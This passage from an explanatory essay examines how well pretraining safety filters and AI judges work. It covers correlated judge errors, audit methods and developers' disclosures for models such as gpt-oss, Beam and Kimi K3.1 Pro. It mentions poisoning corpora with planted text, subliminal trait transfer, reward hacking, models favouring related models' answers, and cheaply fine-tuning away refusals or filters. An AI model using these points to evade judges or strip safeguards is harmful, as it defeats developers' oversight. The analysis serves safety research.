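The gap of ten points understates the problem. A judge with the same recall but random misses would leave 14.5% of the papers and 14.5% of the posts in the corpus, whereas this one leaves 5% of the papers and all of the posts. If the posts contain practical details that the papers omit, the model learns those details as if the data were unfiltered. Under the formula from Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, random misses would cut a strong model's odds of showing a skill to about 16% of their original value. With this judge, the odds for a skill taught only in the posts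 would not change.

Lowering the threshold may not help either. If slang posts about weapons get the same scores as ordinary chatter, the filter can't remove them without removing the chatter too.

Two studies of quality filters suggest how such gaps arise. The classifiers in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* learned to distinguish a small set of good examples from ordinary web text. A text gets a high score if it is much more likely to occur among the examples than on the web, so even a good example scores low if it looks like an ordinary web page. Models trained only on the highest-scoring web text became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth of the good examples. A harm classifier trained to distinguish harmful examples from ordinary web pages probably has a similar weakness and gives low scores to harmful pages that look ordinary.

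Gao found that the share of book-like documents in his training sets stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of the data, then dropped sharply. Documents resembling medical abstracts started to disappear even earlier. The classifier had learned to recognise one kind of good text and treated other kinds as bad.

People may also plant harmful text on the web so that models learn from it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planted text can remain in a pretraining corpus after curation.

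A judge can sometimes catch harmful text from a category missing from its labels, because it can generalise from the harmful texts it has seen. A developer can test this by leaving a known category out of the labels, retraining the judge and checking how much of that category it still flags. If recall on forum posts drops sharply when the labels include only papers, the judge will probably also miss other kinds of harmful text that nobody thought to label.

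### Using the same judge to filter and to evaluate

Suppose a model trained on unfiltered text writes 100 toxic answers in every 10,000, and a judge can recognise 80 of them. A model trained on text filtered with this judge writes only 8 toxic answers that the judge can recognise, but still writes 20 that it can't.

| | Before filtering | After filtering | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic answers | 100 | 28 | 72% |
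| Flagged by the same judge | 80 | 8 | 90% |
| Flagged by an independent judge | 80 | about 22 | 72% |

In this invented example, the independent judge also misses a fifth of toxic answers, but its misses are unrelated to the filter's, so it measures the reduction correctly. The filter's own judge overstates the reduction because it misses the kinds of toxic answers that were absent from its training examples.

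Several of the best-known experiments have this weakness, including those by Korbak and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues noticed a related problem when their methods reduced the estimated probability of toxic output after harmless prompts to around 0.01. They questioned whether an imperfect classifier could meaningfully measure further improvements at that level, and turned to human raters.

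Re-scoring takes little work because the developer can reuse the same outputs. *TIDIER* (2026), which describes a method for making image generators less hateful, re-scored its generated images with three other evaluators that had different training data and definitions of harm. The absolute scores differed, but all three ranked the competing methods in nearly the same order as the original classifier. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't specific to one classifier, though the check covered only some of the methods and one image generator.

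### When the judge and the model share faults

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

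If two judges each miss a share $p$ of harmful documents and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two judges each miss 20% of cases, they both miss 4% when their errors are independent and 8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.25. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that correlation between pairs of models judging the same claims. The pairs wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false claims. Applying a simple classifier to the models' internal activations lowered this to 9.1%, but only because the classifier was more accurate. Its errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

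Adding more judges helps only up to a point. If $k$ judges have errors of the same size and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error, relative to that of one judge, is

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging four judges cuts the error variance to 44% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can cut it below 25%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that averaging removes the errors that the judges don't share. It also cites evidence that models can recognise and favour answers from related models, even when people rate the alternatives equally good.

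Shared faults can come from the base model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model's leanings persist in the reward model. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models based on Google's Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

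The same differences appeared in the base models' own predictions, and they persisted when Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both families on identical preference data. A bias toward "freedom" over "love" isn't a safety problem in itself. But if a reward model and the model it helps to train have the same base, they may also share harmful biases, which the reward model is then unlikely to correct.

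Judges from different developers should share fewer errors, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, since many models learn from much of the same web text. Human labels are a better check, although people have biases too. In subliminal learning, where a trait passes from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it, even a judge with independent errors would find nothing to flag.

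### How to audit a judge

An independent judge can help to estimate how much harmful text a filter misses. The developer runs both judges on the same sample and has people confirm which flagged documents are really harmful. Let $a$ be the number that only the first judge flagged, $b$ the number that only the second flagged, and $c$ the number that both flagged. If the judges' errors are independent, the number that both missed is about

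$$\frac{ab}{c}.$$

Ecologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. For 1,000 harmful documents and two judges with 80% recall each, if their errors were independent, the estimated number missed by both would be $160\times160/640=40$, which is correct. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, both judges would miss the same 80 documents, but the estimate would be $120\times120/680$, or about 21. Shared faults increase the number of missed documents while lowering the estimate, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

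To find what all the judges miss, people have to label a sample of documents from below the threshold. The sample has to include documents with very low scores, because a harmful document that the judges miss can score far below the threshold. Random sampling takes a lot of reading. If people find nothing harmful in 5,000 random documents that the filter kept, they can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below 0.06%, which still allows up to 600 harmful documents in every million.

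A developer can learn more from the same amount of labelling by sampling some groups more heavily, such as specialist sites, less common languages and documents on which two judges disagree. The developer then needs to weight the results by each group's share of the corpus. Labellers should not see the judge's scores, which could influence their decisions.

An audit of a reward model should compare answers before and after selection. If the answers chosen by best-of-64 sampling are longer, more confident or more agreeable than the rest but no more accurate, the model is rewarding surface features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such a test with answers from at least two models.

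The most complete check is to train small models with and without the filter. Gao's experiment is a good template because it varied the filter's strictness while keeping the amount of training text fixed. For a safety filter, the developer should use tests made without the judge and measure each kind of harm separately, because an average could hide a category that the judge missed completely. Small models may be too weak to answer exam questions about weapons, but their loss on held-out harmful documents can still show what they learned.

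It also helps to use more than one kind of measurement. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, stricter filtering usually improved benchmark scores, but the models often became worse at predicting the examples used to define quality. Testing models of several sizes helps too, because Mohri and colleagues found that a filter that helps small models may not help large ones.

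## What do AI developers do, and when is filtering worth its cost?

Developers rarely publish the checks that would show how well a safety filter worked. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few sentences in the documents that companies release with their models.

### What developers disclose

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* surveyed the documents for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025. The documents for six families mentioned selecting data for safety. The descriptions were one to three sentences long for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, a paragraph each for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4, and a section for IBM's Granite 3.3. Some of these descriptions concern later safety training rather than pretraining. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5 didn't mention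 selecting data for safety, though their developers may still have done it. The survey also found that developers often leave out how much data they removed and how much compute the filtering took.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. The phrase doesn't specify what Google used to judge the data or how much it removed. The policies listed alongside it mostly concern output such as hate speech, sexual content and personal information, so the filtering was probably meant more to shape behaviour than to remove dangerous knowledge.

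In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI attributed companies' secrecy about pretraining to competition and the fear of copyright claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and found training data to be one of the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The questions and the list of companies had changed, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Companies that publish a model's parameters may still disclose little about its data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which publish parameters, averaged 30. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

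The weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic is much better documented. They compare several judges, give the threshold and report results for models trained with and without the filter. They don't state what share of the data the filter removed, and they describe the model only as medium-sized. Their research post also doesn't show which Claude models, if any, Anthropic trained on data filtered this way.

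### Halving the biology text in gpt-oss

OpenAI removed "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons during pretraining, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets.

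Wallace and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of filtering gpt-oss's biology data. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general science and maths tests but whose biology data OpenAI hadn't filtered in the same way. If the filtering had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't distort its scores, and found no clear gap between the two models. They conclude that filtering brought no easy gains.

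This is weak evidence against filtering. A model trained on a fact fifty times instead of a hundred has probably still learned it, so halving a dataset is a weak intervention. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide a small effect. Training a second gpt-oss on the full data would have settled the question, but it would have required another pretraining run.

To justify releasing the model, OpenAI relied more on a different test, in which Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, on the assumption that an attacker might do the same. The fine-tuned model was still weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, and was only slightly ahead of other open-weight models at biology. This test is more informative about the danger of the release than a description of the filter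 would be, because it measures what an attacker could end up with.

### One paragraph about Beam

The American company Reflection trained Beam, its first open-weight model, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is about 150 pages long but covers safety filtering in a single paragraph. It does not specify whether the automated filters for sexual content and personal data were word lists or large language models, and it gives no threshold, share of data removed or error rate. Reflection promises to tailor detection to individual harms in future.

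None of the categories it names would filter out knowledge of pathogens. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about laboratory work with viruses that could be used as weapons, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared. The top five models were within a point of each other, and a 100-question test has a standard error of about five points, so Beam's lead means little. But all 13 models scored above the 31% that Reflection uses as its reference for human experts.

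Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because it judges releases by what they add to the open models already available. This is a reasonable way to assess one release, but it weakens every developer's reason to filter, since each unfiltered model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hacking test

The Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison that most developers don't. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, and reported that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws:

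| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The comparison is informative because the 90.5% comes from a version of the same model, not an earlier release. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. K3.1 Pro still scored 48 points higher than K3, and would have scored 57 points higher without the cuts.

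Whether that counts as success depends on the aim. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the cuts made a difference, because on this test the uncut version would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model and the released one didn't. But the cuts did not make the model bad at hacking, and an attacker who can download either the released version or DeepSeek's model has lost very little.

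The drop was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot kept the general coding data, and a model that can analyze a program well can often find ways to break it. Nobody has tested the formula from the chess experiments on hacking, but if it applies, the share of the odds that remained (about 45%) would put $\tau$, the contribution of other data relative to the skill's own examples, at no more than about 0.8, compared with 0.015 for the strong chess model. $\tau$ would be lower if some hacking material remained, which may well be the case because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and may have kept what K3 had already learned.

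It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from filtering text. Baptista reports that Moonshot removed cyber data from both the training corpus and the environments for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards, and the second removal could have had the larger effect. One version already scores 90.5% on the test, so harder tasks might show a wider gap. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a difficult government evaluation in which K3 never managed to run code of its choice through flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average.

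### Why Anthropic preferred guardrails

Anthropic considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. An employee who works on misuse explained why publicly in 2026. He granted that if a model doesn't know something dangerous, it no longer matters whether someone talks it out of its refusals or steals its parameters. But removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects. Making the model truly unhelpful with weapons would probably have meant removing a very broad part of biology and chemistry, and he doubted that the lower risk would be worth the loss to medicine and research. He also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to look things up. Anthropic relies instead on guardrails, which it can update when a new attack appears.

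This is compatible with the 2025 post, which reported no significant loss of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues removed a third of their model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That may be a good result for a filter and still be far too little to stop a much stronger model with web access from helping someone.

A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that outsiders need more evidence before they count this against filtering. Anthropic hadn't published how elaborate its broader filters were, how much knowledge of neighbouring science the models lost, or whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding more general biology data made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. A large company can afford such experiments,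 since another participant estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would cost about 20,000 dollars.

Even a perfect filter doesn't stop an agent from looking up the missing facts, so the developer needs another safeguard to keep the agent from using them. The filter would be redundant only if that safeguard always worked. Searching also takes knowledge, so filtering may make the facts harder to find. *Open Technical Problems* points out that human experts find answers in their field better than novices do, but that nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models trained with and without material on the subject.

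### The same filter is worth more in an open model

Much of the disagreement comes from thinking about different kinds of model. Suppose guardrails block a share $g$ of the harm a model could do, and a filter would prevent a share $r$ of whatever gets through. The filter then prevents

$$r(1-g)$$

of the total. If $r$ is 30% and the guardrails of a closed model block 95%, the filter prevents 1.5% of the harm. If the same model is open and users switch the guardrails off, it prevents the full 30%. The numbers are invented, but the loss to legitimate users is the same in both cases, so a filter can easily be worth its cost in one and not in the other.

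The evidence that $g$ is close to zero for open-weight models is strong. Wallace and colleagues used further training to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, with its general abilities intact. The government evaluators found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Developers also can't withdraw the weights once they're released, which is why the UK AI Security Institute calls the misuse risk from open models "persistent and irreversible" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

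Advocates therefore have a good case that filtering is the most durable safeguard an open-weight model can have, but the case is weaker than it sounds because $r$ shrinks when attackers can retrain the model. Undoing a filter has cost less than 100 dollars in some experiments. Besides text that is hard to obtain, the best candidates for filtering are subjects that few legitimate users need and that no comparable open model already covers. Virology protocols meet these criteria better than hacking does. Moonshot itself argues that capable open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and a filter that weakens attackers also reduces that help.

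For closed models, subjects with few legitimate users are better candidates for filtering. The Anthropic employee did not rule out removing papers on AI control, the methods developers use to contain a model that might be working against them.

### A separate model for vetted users

Some of the loss is avoidable if only specialists need the dangerous knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher proposed that a company pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two copies. The company would fine-tune the first copy as usual and offer it to nearly everyone. It would train the second on the removed text before fine-tuning it, and allow only registered users, such as biologists at known institutions, to use it.

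The second copy need not cost much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that a developer could train dual-use content back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, without starting again, but that an adversary would still find this expensive. These claims are in tension because the training is the same for both, so the risk depends on who has access to the parameters. Cheap retraining is purely an advantage if the developer keeps them private, but if it publishes the filtered copy, anyone with the right data can build the specialist version without registering.

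The alternatives are a removable module, as in GRAM, or the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggested. A database is easier to update and audit, because the company can log who retrieved what. But a model that looks up a paper when asked may understand it less well than one trained on the whole field, so specialists might get worse help. All three options require someone to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Scientists at large institutions would pass easily, while students, independent researchers and people in countries with few recognised laboratories could be left with the weaker model.

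### What a useful disclosure would contain

Outsiders could judge a filter much better if developers published six things:

- The label policy, meaning the written definition of what the judge should flag and what it should leave alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether a text is harmful depends on context, so a heading such as "dangerous content" settles very little.
- The threshold, with the kind of judge, its calibration and the reason for the choice.
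- The share of documents and tokens removed, for each stage of training and each major language.
- The estimated recall, with its margin of error.
- False positive rates for different dialects, groups and subjects.
- Results with and without the filter, on harmful and harmless abilities, and again after hostile fine-tuning if the model is open. Without an unfiltered twin, nobody can tell what a filter did, as Maiwald and colleagues note of Evo 2.

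The label policy also matters because filtering can be used for censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that a trained classifier can remove a viewpoint from a corpus as easily as it removes dangerous instructions, and that filtering a public dataset also affects the models of other companies that don't know about the filtering. If a developer publishes its policy, outsiders can test the model against it, though publishing the policy doesn't prove that the developer followed it.

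A developer already knows its filtering threshold and the share of data it removed, so publishing them takes almost no work. Measuring recall and error rates by group requires labelled samples, and training a twin model requires a second run, though a small run would be enough. Developers are justified in withholding the removed documents and any keyword list precise enough to help someone collect them again.
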